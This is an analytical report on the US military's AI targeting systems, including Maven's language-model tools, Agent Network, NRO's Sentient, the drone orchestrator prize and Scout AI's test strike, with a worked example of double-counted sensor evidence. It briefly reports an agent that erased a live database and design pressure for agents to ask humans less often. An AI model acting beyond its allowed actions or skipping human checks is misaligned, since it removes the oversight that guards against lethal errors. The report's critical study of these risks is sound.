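Language models arrived years after image recognition. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would offer Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer that connects Maven to language models. CSIS saw unpublished Palantir documents that describe three of the resulting tools. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can access an organisation's data and tools, and Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build small functions that call a language model.

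Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An image model may label forty lorries on forty days, while a language model could detect that they always leave the same depot on a Tuesday. Batir also said that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An anonymous official at the same agency said the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was measured.

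According to Klare, commanders can now ask the combined system for lists of targets by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have it rank the targets by strategic importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. This gives a language model a part in deciding what to look for, and the loop from damage report to new list closely resembles an agent's. An illustrative example that Palantir published on its blog in March 2026 goes slightly further, with an agent that receives detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps. CSIS doesn't report that any unit worked this way.

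The best account of wartime use comes from logistics. When the Iran war began, Transportation Command put data scientists on its operations floor and told them to deliver a first version of each tool within 24 hours. They built about 33 apps in two weeks. One picked out incoming State Department cables that affected bases or overflight rights. Another summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a task that used to take four or five people hours. If a summary misses a late shipment, the error will probably come to light when the shipment fails to arrive, but mistakes in a target list can be much harder to find, especially after the strike has destroyed the evidence.

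### Maven's growth

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to give thousands of users at five combatant commands access to Maven (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later it had more than 20,000 users. At a conference in September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, and he connected the increase to the Iran war (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). According to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), the Marine Corps opened accounts from 1 October to authorised personnel at every level of the units covered.

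These counts cover everyone with access, including many people who plan transport or read maps. No published figure shows how many use Maven to propose or approve targets. The growth still matters for targeting because it makes Maven a shared source of facts for different staffs. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Staff who once found discrepancies by comparing two systems may now have only one to consult.

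### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

The air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley later swore in a court declaration that US forces had used 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, and Task & Purpose confirmed that the document was authentic. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days.

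Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. That rate is evidence that the whole organisation could produce and carry out orders very quickly, but it does not show how long anyone considered each target or how carefully staffs prepared the files. Many people can work on different targets at once. The White House total also includes some 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, and staffs can prepare files on factories and permanent missile sites years before a war. Old files can be dangerous too, as Central Command's preliminary findings on the strike on a school in Minab suggest.

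Stanley said in the declaration that Maven had "enabled" the strikes. That could mean that the software found the targets, ranked them, matched them with weapons or only displayed them on a map while people did the rest. In the quoted passages, he didn't state how many targets came from an AI detection, how many were already on a list, or how often a person rejected what the software proposed. The rejection rate would be especially useful, because staff who never reject a proposal are probably not checking much.

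The declaration has also caused confusion about which model took part. The Justice Department filed it in a lawsuit over the power supply for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to argue that the case threatened national security. Stanley therefore had a reason to stress how much the military relied on xAI's model Grok. Common Dreams reported that Grok itself had enabled the strikes, but in the passage quoted by L'Orient Today, Stanley credits Maven as a whole and separately states that Grok is in use there. After the war had begun, CSIS reported that Claude had powered Maven's language tools up to that point. If so, Grok probably had little to do with the first four days.

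Stanley also wrote in his statement to Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Both claims may be true, but of different tasks. A computer can match an aircraft to a target in seconds, while several headquarters still need hours to agree on a day's strikes. Most of the questioning happens during that second process, so its length is the better guide to how much time people have to object.

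Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become a formality when people rely on the software's output. Klare reports her concern alongside the official position that officers review every target before a strike. Both could be right, since an officer may review every target without adding any judgement to what the software produced.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026, two weeks before Hegseth's six-month deadline. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders "within seconds". The AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir supplies the underlying command software, and Lumbra,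 a smaller firm run by veterans and former intelligence officials, supplies the orchestrator. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, lists operational planning and "predictive targeting" among the uses.

The main difference from the Maven demonstrations is that users there start the process by clicking on a detection or asking a question, whereas an agent that scans continuously decides without prompting that something deserves attention. The agent therefore has a large part in determining what to look for. To turn a finding into an option, it also has to identify what it has found, at least provisionally, and work out what the force could do about it. The announcement doesn't mention sending out sensors, so collection staff may still choose where to look.

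Stanley called the project "warfighting AI at operational scale", but the same release said it would be tested and evaluated throughout development and fielding. The release named no unit that had used the agents and gave no test results, so Agent Network is best classed as announced and in development. Stanley told Congress in May that his office and European Command were also building an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative, but gave almost no detail. More public information is available about the Pentagon's prize for drone orchestrators and the Air Force's trials of AI-written attack plans.

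The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves commanders in charge of every decision. The claim about striking is clear, but "select" is harder to pin down, because the assurance covers the commander's final choice and not the agents' shortlist. If the agents go through ten thousand reports and show a commander three options, the commander selects one but can't review everything the agents discarded in the seconds that the system is meant to save.

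In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a Defense Department intelligence security official said with some enthusiasm that offices across the department were starting to use agents and let people build their own. But the official also said that keeping track of how each agent performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official doesn't work on Agent Network and was talking about the whole department. Stanley had told Congress the month before that the department's general AI portal had already deployed more than 60,000 agents.

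The two statements are compatible, because the department was describing what one set of agents has permission to do, while the official was describing how hard it is to know what thousands of others are doing. In practice, the two sets may not stay separate. Stanley mentions that agents on the general portal give guidance on the law of armed conflict. An officer could copy that guidance into a target file, and the commander who approved the strike would then have relied on an agent outside Agent Network, perhaps without knowing it.

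Defense One also reports a technical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, and Sikka argues that if a task needs more than the model can do in its answer, the model will sometimes make something up. An agent can partly get around this by writing out more intermediate steps or by using a tool call to pass a calculation to ordinary software. Neither helps much if the agent doesn't recognise that a problem is too hard for it. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he too worries most about confident agents that run without a log or a responsible person. He pointed to a company whose agent erased a live database.

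### A change of model, budgets and an unnamed director

While Maven was growing, the Pentagon replaced the language model inside it. Hegseth's strategy required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude within six months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October Palantir's technology chief considered the replacement complete and said it had not affected operations.

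Sankar's company has an interest in making the switch sound easy. His remark is evidence that work continued, but staff can keep working with either of two models even if the models rank the same targets differently. An agent's instructions and thresholds are tuned to a particular model, so changing the model is a reason to retest the whole agent. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has promised never again to depend on one supplier. That promise and Hegseth's order to install new models within 30 days could together force testers to repeat their work several times a year, under a strategy that treats slow testing as an obstacle.

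The Pentagon's spending plans suggest that it expects Maven to last. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget, by the end of September. Palantir's contract for the system has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, reports that the department requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to extend access. CSIS gives a figure of $2.3 billion, which also covers the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management system. Feinberg's separate order in August to spend up to $243.9 million on Palantir services concerned delays in munitions production and didn't mention Maven.

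It has become harder to find out who is responsible for the system. In the autumn the AI office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Its redesigned website now names only its two most senior officials. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, asked in late November who was directing the Maven programme. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm a name, and an anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the post.

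## Software that decides where sensors look

When the Pentagon announced Agent Network, it didn't explain who would choose where sensors look. That choice, whether made by a person or by software, limits the evidence a commander can weigh. US intelligence agencies have been trying to automate it for at least a decade. The main public example is Sentient, an automatic satellite-tasking programme at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates US spy satellites.

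### From a question to a sensor task

Collection management starts with the few questions that matter most to the commander, such as whether the enemy is about to move its rocket launchers. Staff break each question down into signs a sensor could detect, like lorries leaving a depot or a change in radio traffic. Each sign becomes a requirement that specifies a place, a level of detail and a time after which the answer is useless. The collection manager matches requirements to sensors and sends out the tasks. Analysts then study the results and write reports that answer the commander's question or lead to a new one.

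Requests usually outnumber sensors, so people have to rank the requests. The manager in the lorry story had to consider which request mattered most to the commander, whether her one drone could arrive in time and what it would stop watching if it left. An analyst whose request came last could ask why and argue. This process is slow, but it makes people explain what each look is for.

Satellite collection had serious problems before anyone automated it. The NRO's *SENTIENT Challenge Themes* (2019), one of several heavily redacted papers on the programme that the agency released that year, describes analysts responsible for about 750,000 sites and objects. They spent nearly 65 per cent of their time struggling with data, and only about 55 per cent of them filed their work in the main database. They read less in order to meet deadlines. According to the paper, the agencies missed chances to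 collect because they couldn't act quickly on what they knew or pursue alternative hypotheses.

### Tip and cue

Intelligence staff call it "tip and cue" when one sensor's detection sends another sensor to look. A radar satellite, which can see through cloud, might pick up several large metal objects in a yard. That detection is the tip, and it cues a satellite with a camera, or a drone, to take a sharper picture. People can arrange the second look by telephone, but if the objects are vehicles, they may have left by then. Software can send the request in seconds.

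Cueing concentrates sensors on places where something has already turned up. A yard named in a tip may get four pictures while a quiet one nearby gets none, and someone who opens the files later may wrongly assume that the yard with the thicker file is more important. The cued sensor may also share the weakness of the one that cued it. If both can detect a lorry but neither can show what it carries, the second detection adds little to the case that the lorry carries rockets.

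### What the Sentient documents establish

In talking points from September 2016, the NRO (2019) described Sentient as a research programme with four core functions. It takes in data from many kinds of sensor, works out what the data mean and what is missing, coordinates sensors to fill the gaps, and presents the results to people. The aim was a loop that learns from each result, replacing a sequence in which one office orders a picture and another interprets it later.

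NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019), an undated fact sheet, describes the human role. Analysts or programme staff first break an intelligence problem down into the signs that would reveal an activity and the sensors that could detect them, and build these into what the agency calls a mission thread. The software then watches for the signs, sends alerts and orders more collection based on what is feasible. A display lets analysts see and understand the automated decisions.

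In an invented example (the agency blacked out the real ones), the mission thread for a missile unit leaving its base lists open shed doors, fuel lorries and a burst of radio traffic. If the software picks up the radio traffic, it could order a picture of the sheds and, if the doors are open, pictures of the roads. People decided in advance what to look for, much as an artillery staff fills in a high-payoff list for AFATDS, but the software decides where to look next, which AFATDS could not do.

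It is harder to establish how much of this worked. The NRO's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019) distinguishes the long-term vision, which included "autonomous tasking", from what the agency was then funding, a research environment for demonstrating the technology. But Sentient was also being used outside the laboratory to some extent. The fact sheet offers training in how to open an account and retrieve the pictures. In a communications plan from about the same period, the NRO (2019) mentions current users and "Sentient-driven collection", and notes that Congress was asking how the agency was building Sentient into its collection management systems. The Black Vault, a website that collects released government records, reports that documents released in 2022 show Sentient detecting an unidentified object.

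It is well established that the NRO built software to order satellite collection automatically, and that analysts used it on real data. Claims that Sentient now steers the US satellite fleet by itself are inference. In a much-quoted 2019 description, the journalist Sarah Scoles wrote only that it "is (or at least aims to be)" a tool that points satellites at whatever it predicts will be most interesting. The released papers don't show what share of satellite tasks Sentient orders, which of them need a person's consent, or how often it points satellites at the wrong place. They also don't link it to any strike.

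The communications plan also suggests that analysts had doubts. One of its goals was to raise their confidence in Sentient compared with "standing-deck" collection, in which satellites work through a fixed list of places on a schedule. Scheduled collection wastes many pictures on places where nothing has changed, but it also produces pictures of places that nobody suspects, and analysts learn from these what an ordinary yard looks like.

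### Language models at the NRO

The Sentient papers don't mention language models, but the NRO's director, Chris Scolese, has since described plans that involve them. Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* (2025) reports that operators used to command each satellite separately, and that Scolese wants users to query the whole constellation instead. He gave the example of asking how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait. The software would choose the satellites, angles and times, and combine the results into one report.

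Scolese (2026) said in a May speech, *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, that the agency was fielding a framework of agents that use language models to turn plain requests into instructions for its systems. "Collection agents" would help monitor gaps in information and drive new collection for the military's priorities. He didn't mention Sentient, so it is only a guess that the new agents grew out of it.

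Scolese's main reason is that he expects the NRO's fleet to outgrow what human operators can manage. The agency has launched more than 200 satellites in about two years. *NRO deputy* (Mesch, 2025) quotes the agency's deputy as saying that the days of humans in the loop "are over". The remark accompanied a strategy for using AI across the agency and concerned intelligence work, so it doesn't contradict the Pentagon's promise that people will approve strikes. It does mean that the person approving a strike may be relying on pictures that software decided to take.

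Even the question about ships involves some judgement. Before the user gets a number, a person or a program has to decide whether one pass over the strait is enough, what to do about the part under cloud and whether a fishing boat counts. A collection manager might phone the user to ask. An agent might ask too, or it might decide for itself and report a total.

### Lattice and low confidence

Lattice, the command software made by the defence company Anduril, has a simpler rule for when to collect more data. According to Davidovic's summary of the company's description, it combines data from many sensors and can recommend sending a drone to collect more when the data are poor or confidence in them is low. Once someone has made a decision, it can also pass tasks to the drones and other equipment connected to it. Davidovic notes that Lattice uses deep learning, but that no public evidence shows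 a language model at its core.

A rule that requests another look when confidence is low is sensible, since a tired operator may forget to ask for one. But the rule won't catch a mistake made with high confidence, such as labelling a water tanker a fuel lorry with 95 per cent confidence. It therefore depends on the confidence figure being accurate, and repeated looks at the same object can make that figure much too high.

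### Five looks at one site

Suppose satellites photograph a walled site that could be a military depot or a civilian haulage yard. Before the first picture, analysts put the chance that the site is military at 0.5. Every picture shows vehicles, and a picture of a military site is 1.5 times as likely to show vehicles as a picture of a civilian one.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each picture. It is easiest to work with odds, which are the chance that the site is military divided by the chance that it isn't:

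new odds = old odds × 1.5

The odds start at 1. After one picture they are 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.6. If each picture counts as independent evidence, the odds after five pictures are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the probability is 0.88.

| Pictures showing vehicles | Chance of a military site if each picture is fresh evidence | Chance if the later pictures repeat the first |
|---|---|---|
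| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The middle column assumes that the pictures are independent, meaning that for someone who already knows what kind of site it is, one picture gives no clue about what the next will show. That is false if the same lorries stayed parked all week. The second picture would then show them whether or not the site was military, so it should not change the odds. Five pictures of the same five parked lorries provide no more evidence than one, and the right figure is 0.6. Real cases usually fall between the two columns.

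A drone watching the gate for an hour during the day could have settled the matter. Suppose it would see what looked like customers collecting ordinary goods at 80 per cent of haulage yards but at only 4 per cent of military depots. There would be about one chance in three of seeing this at the site, and it would lower the chance that the site is military from 0.6 to 0.07. If the drone saw no customers, the chance would rise to 0.88, which would justify the figure that the five pictures seemed to support.

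Nobody ordered the hour of observation at the gate. The commander receives a package with five clear pictures, five correct labels and a figure of 0.88. Checking every picture wouldn't reveal the problem, because the pictures contain no errors and the package doesn't record the observation that wasn't made.

This mistake can happen even when the sensors and image model work well, if the software counts detections without checking whether they are independent. Davidovic suspects that older systems for combining sensor data mostly display the most confident reading, perhaps with a count of how many other sensors agreed. To a commander in a hurry, "five sensors agree" sounds like five independent confirmations.

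The problem gets worse when an agent can order its own pictures, and with hundreds of satellites overhead, repeat pictures are easy to get. If an agent with the same 80 per cent threshold as the one at the brickworks kept photographing the walled site and multiplied the odds each time, it would pass the threshold on the fourth picture, although the true probability would still be 60 per cent.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

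People make the same mistake without software. In the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport. A strike cell in Qatar was looking for the next attack. The Post Millennial reports that US forces believed a white Toyota Corolla was the car described in intelligence about an imminent threat. The driver was an aid worker, Zamarai Ahmadi. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* recounts that the cell followed him as he drove around the city. After about eight hours of surveillance, a US drone fired on the car. The strike killed seven children and three men, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

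Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, investigated the strike. He was outside the chain of command that had ordered it, and his team interviewed 29 people. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him calling the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people.

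The eight hours of video were weaker evidence than their length suggests, because the cell was following one car on one hypothesis, and each stop seemed to fit it. In terms of the walled-site example, the cell had many pictures and treated them as more independent than they were. The Pentagon kept the full report classified, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which further observation would have cleared Ahmadi. Finding out who he worked for would presumably have helped more than another hour of video of his car.

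Extra looks would not have fixed everything. Investigators who reviewed the footage found that a child was visible in the compound two minutes before the launch. The camera was pointed at the right place, but Said was certain that nobody in the cell had noticed the child. Time was part of the problem. Said explained in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that he had weeks to review data that the cell had to digest in hours.

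Said warned several times against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from such an unusual one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* counters that his own account raises doubts about the programme's basic methods. Both have a point, since the threat and the deadline were exceptional but following a suspect's car and interpreting each stop is not an unusual technique. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) cites research on more than 2,000 incidents that traced half of the civilian harm cases in Afghanistan to misidentification.

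Crootof, a law professor, fears that AI will multiply such errors because it lets operators engage more targets. She doesn't think adding a person at the end is enough, and wants the whole decision process designed better. An agent given the same assumption about the white Corolla could have tracked the car more closely than people did, found more stops that fit the assumption, and produced a more coherent target package.

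### The case for letting software choose

Automation could also reduce confirmation bias, because designers can have an agent investigate a different question. The Kabul cell was trying to find out whether the driver was about to attack. A separate agent could have looked only for the most plausible innocent explanation and requested the sensor observation that would best test it. A junior analyst would find it awkward to challenge a senior officer this way all day, but an agent can do it for every target on the list.

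The NRO had something similar in mind for Sentient. The challenge themes paper called for machines that would test alternative hypotheses and pick out behaviour that didn't fit any known pattern. In a one-page note on the programme, the NRO (2019) wrote that future collection should "confirm or deny" a hypothesis. The communications plan is less balanced, calling for mission threads with several indicators "supporting hypotheses" about an event. Software following a thread that lists only the signs of a missile unit on the move will find those signs more easily than it will recognise a farm with similar lorries.

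Software can also work out which observation would be most useful. For the walled site, a sixth picture of the same lorries would leave the chance at 0.6 whatever it showed, while an hour watching the gate would raise or lower it a lot, so a program that compared the two would choose the gate. But someone has to supply the program with estimates of how often customers turn up at haulage yards and at depots. A language model could easily produce these numbers, but they might be little better than guesses.

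There are hundreds of thousands of sites and too few analysts to look carefully at most of them. Agents could check many more, including places where nothing has prompted a sensor to look. They could also follow up contradictions. Davidovic imagines an agent that compares a drone's count of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a small convoy and an intercepted request for fuel. The agent treats the mismatch as a clue, whereas older software might average the figures or drop one. She thinks such agents would probably choose sensor tasks better and faster than people do, but she objects to the loss of human judgement.

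Armed forces could test whether agents choose better looks than collection managers. They could replay old cases in which the truth is now known, let both request looks, and count how often each group found the decisive one. The released Sentient papers contain no results of this kind. Scolese said in May that the NRO can check that its AI systems work and give acceptable results, but that proving the results are the best possible "remains difficult". A missing look is especially hard to detect with such checks, because a collection plan can run perfectly and still leave out the gate.

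### What a target package would have to record

In NRO's *Dr. Scolese speaks at AAS Goddard Space Science Symposium* (2026), Scolese calls for AI output that is "understandable and auditable", so that users can confirm where a piece of data started and where it ended up. That would help a commander check each picture in a package, but to notice a missing picture, the commander would also need a record of the choices behind the collection. The table applies this to the agent's version of the lorry story.

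| Entry in the package | At the brickworks | What the commander could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The question behind each look | "Does this lorry supply the rocket launchers?" | Nobody asked what else the lorry might be doing there |
| Time, sensor and source of each piece of evidence | One drone video and one classifier score | The label rests on a single observation |
| Looks that the agent considered, or that someone refused or cancelled | No look at the yard next door | The night deliveries may belong to another site |
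| What each sensor stopped watching | The drone left a road | Someone may have needed that road watched |
| The finding that would most change the label, and whether anyone looked for it | Crates with ordinary goods inside; nobody checked | The package contains no test of the innocent explanation |

The times matter for old evidence as well as repeated evidence, as the outdated imagery at Minab suggests. Most of these entries would take an agent almost no extra work, because its program already logs every tool call. Reading them would take the commander time, which the agent is supposed to save. For most targets, a single line at the top might be enough, such as "five pictures, one independent observation, no view of the gate."

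An agent's list of the sensor looks it considered and rejected will omit any that never appeared in its plans, and a second agent built on the same model may well omit the same ones. The target package would therefore also need a statement from someone who had no part in building the case, saying what they would want to see before anyone fired.

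## Plain-language commands to drones

The Pentagon wants troops to be able to give orders in ordinary English to agents that move sensors. In January 2026 it offered up to $100 million for software that would let one person direct a mixed fleet of drones by speaking or typing. A month later the Californian start-up Scout AI showed a drone strike on an unarmed truck that had begun with a typed command. Ordinary sentences leave out many details, which the software has to supply.

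### The orchestrator prize

The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes an orchestrator that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. The unit ran the contest with the Navy and US Special Operations Command's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). According to NextGen Defense, a military technology site, the unit wanted only software, which had to work on existing vehicles with little modification and stay within limits the operator sets.

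The main reason for the prize is a shortage of operators. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) calls the DAWG essentially a new name for Replicator. That programme was meant to buy thousands of autonomous drones quickly, but it missed a delivery goal in August 2025. Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front line that year, but its units use one operator per drone, and US commanders can't spare that many people.

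Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the DAWG's director, wants troops to command drones the way they command people, using language that covers "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" rather than clicking through menus. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) adds that speech is practical because most people talk faster than they type, especially under stress, and soldiers in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. One advantage of menus, which Donovan didn't mention, is that an empty box shows the user that a detail such as the end time is missing, an omission they may not notice when speaking.

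The unit gave companies some sample commands. One tells five craft to form up in echelon left, a staggered diagonal line, which leaves little to interpret beyond the spacing. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software has to decide what a threat is to carry out the second command, so what looks like a simple order to wait also includes identification, one of the five decisions in the lorry story.

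Companies had until 25 January to enter the contest, twelve days after it was announced, and had to be ready to start testing within ten days of being chosen. The unit planned five phases over six months, dropped any company that failed a phase and let nobody join late. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the early phases dealt only with code, while later ones used real vehicles and moved on to "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally to what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* takes this to mean finding targets and ultimately engaging them. If so, the winning software would be used throughout the kill chain.

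### Who entered, and for which part

AI companies disagreed about how much of this work their models should do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected, but that its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or have authority over targeting. Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together on the entire project. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's proposal succeeded, but that the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also applied while it was arguing with the Pentagon about limits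 on the military use of its models.

Several defence officials told Bloomberg that they too wanted generative AI limited to translating commands, not controlling how the drones behave, The Decoder reports. How much this limits the model depends on what counts as translation. If the model only restates the operator's order in a set format, and returns it when details are missing, it has little influence on the operation. If it also fills in the missing details, it may determine what counts as a threat at Line Bravo, and the drones will act on its answer even though another company's software flies them. The reports don't explain how OpenAI's partners handle incomplete orders, so OpenAI's restriction could be quite strong or quite weak.

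The Pentagon hasn't named a winner. On 19 November 2026 it announced that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The contest seems to have run well past its planned six months. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps run the Pentagon's drone programmes, said the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and reduces the operator's workload. The software can reduce that workload only by taking over some of the operator's choices.

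### From a sentence to a flight path

In these systems, a language model generally starts by picking out the goal of a command and any limits on it. It fills in missing details from a map, a database, its standing instructions or whatever its training makes likely, then divides the job among the available vehicles. Ordinary software can check the result against fixed rules, such as closed airspace or a minimum battery level, before the instructions go to the flight software that steers each vehicle.

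Scout AI (2026) describes the last stage in its announcement of Fury, its orchestrator. Vehicles accept commands in different formats, so Fury reads each vehicle's documentation and the definitions of the functions it can use, then writes instructions in that vehicle's format. This way, engineers don't have to change the flight controllers. Each instruction is a tool call, like the agent's request for a drone in the lorry story.

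Flight software needs an exact position and height, so the orchestrator has to replace every vague phrase, such as "near the bridge", with something exact. The resulting command doesn't show which parts came from the officer and which the model added, unless the designers record the difference.

Suppose an officer has four small drones and types, "Keep watch on the bridge and tell me if anything military crosses." Another officer who knew the area would probably understand her well enough, but an agent would have to settle at least the following points.

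| What the order leaves out | A plausible choice by the agent | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which bridge | The nearest one on the map | She meant the railway bridge downstream |
| How long to watch | Until somebody cancels the order | The drones are busy all night |
| From what distance | Two kilometres, so that nobody hears the drone | The picture is too coarse to tell an army lorry from a civilian one |
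| What counts as military | Armoured vehicles and visible weapons | A covered lorry full of rockets doesn't count |
| What counts as crossing | Reaching the far bank | Soldiers stop halfway and lay explosives |
| How sure to be before reporting | Very sure, to avoid false alarms | The warning comes too late |
| What to do if another task conflicts | Obey the newer order | Nobody is watching the bridge |

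The length of the watch also determines how much of the fleet it uses. Suppose each drone can fly for 40 minutes and the bridge is ten minutes away, which leaves 20 minutes of watching per flight. If changing the battery and checking the drone takes another 20 minutes, each drone can watch for 20 minutes in every hour, and a continuous watch needs three drones. By saying "keep watch", the officer has committed three-quarters of her fleet, perhaps without realising it. If a glance every half hour would have been enough, she could have used only one or two drones.

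The definition of "military" has a less visible effect, because the officer asked to hear only about things that fit it. If no message comes, she will probably conclude that nothing military has crossed, even though the drone may have been too far away, the link may have failed, the agent may have sent the drone elsewhere, or a covered lorry may have crossed without fitting the definition. A human lookout might mention the lorry just in case. An agent could do the same if instructed to report doubtful cases, but the officer might then get a message about every van.

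Conflicts between orders are harder to settle in advance. Suppose a patrol comes under fire three kilometres away and its sergeant asks for the nearest drone, the one at the bridge. Most people would send it. If the request is instead for a routine look at a road, the agent has to compare the two tasks, and the order about the bridge contains nothing about how important that task is. Scout AI claims that Fury enforces priorities and "operational authorities" across the fleet, which would help if someone has already ranked the two people giving orders and their tasks. Otherwise the model has to guess the ranking from the commander's intent, as a junior officer would.

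### Asking or guessing

Asking the officer about all seven gaps would take her longer than using the menus that Donovan wants to replace, so a useful agent has to ask about some gaps and fill in the others itself. Davidovic observes that such agents can decide for themselves when to seek human input. The model's judgement therefore determines which choices the officer hears about, and the model may be least likely to ask when it is confident and wrong.

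She also describes how an agent might carry out a broader order. Told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it could set its own sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating intercepts, then rearrange them when a new aircraft appears on radar, without waiting for a person.

The prize puts pressure on designers to make agents that ask humans for instructions less often. Breaking Defense describes one of the main technical challenges as adapting the plan to new information "without freezing up and asking the human for new instructions". Jamming or a hill may block the signal when the agent needs instructions, so an agent at the bridge that stopped whenever it was unsure would be useless in the places where the Pentagon most wants to use it. The unit's guidance to companies requires the software to keep working when the signal is interrupted, and eventually perhaps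 without any connection to the cloud.

The harm a wrong guess can do depends on the task. If the agent guesses wrong about which bridge to watch, the officer loses an hour of surveillance, but a wrong guess about which truck to destroy could kill people. A sensible design might therefore let the agent guess about routes and distances but make it stop and ask about targets, even if it sometimes misses a target as a result.

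### Scout AI's strike on a truck

Scout AI's demonstration went as far as an explosion. Wired reported it first, and the technology site TechSpot summarises how it worked. Someone entered a command in Fury at a test site in central California. A language model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, planned the mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones. Those models sent commands to the software that handled the driving and flying. The ground vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones, which flew towards the truck. The software then cleared one of them to detonate its charge on impact.

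The company has described commands such as one to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield and send confirmation. This order leaves much less open than the order about the bridge, because a person has already decided what to attack and roughly where it is. The agents mainly have to identify an object that fits the description. They could still pick the wrong truck if two blue trucks are parked east of the airfield, or if the right one has driven away and a farmer's blue truck has arrived.

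TechSpot writes that the system carried out the strike "without real-time human intervention", while Scout AI's announcement describes a human operator who stays "in the loop for supervision". The two accounts seem to describe the same demonstration, and both can be true. Scout AI says that Fury builds a plan, submits it to the commander for approval before starting, and then adjusts it as the situation changes. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and arranged the next steps by itself, ending with a damage assessment.

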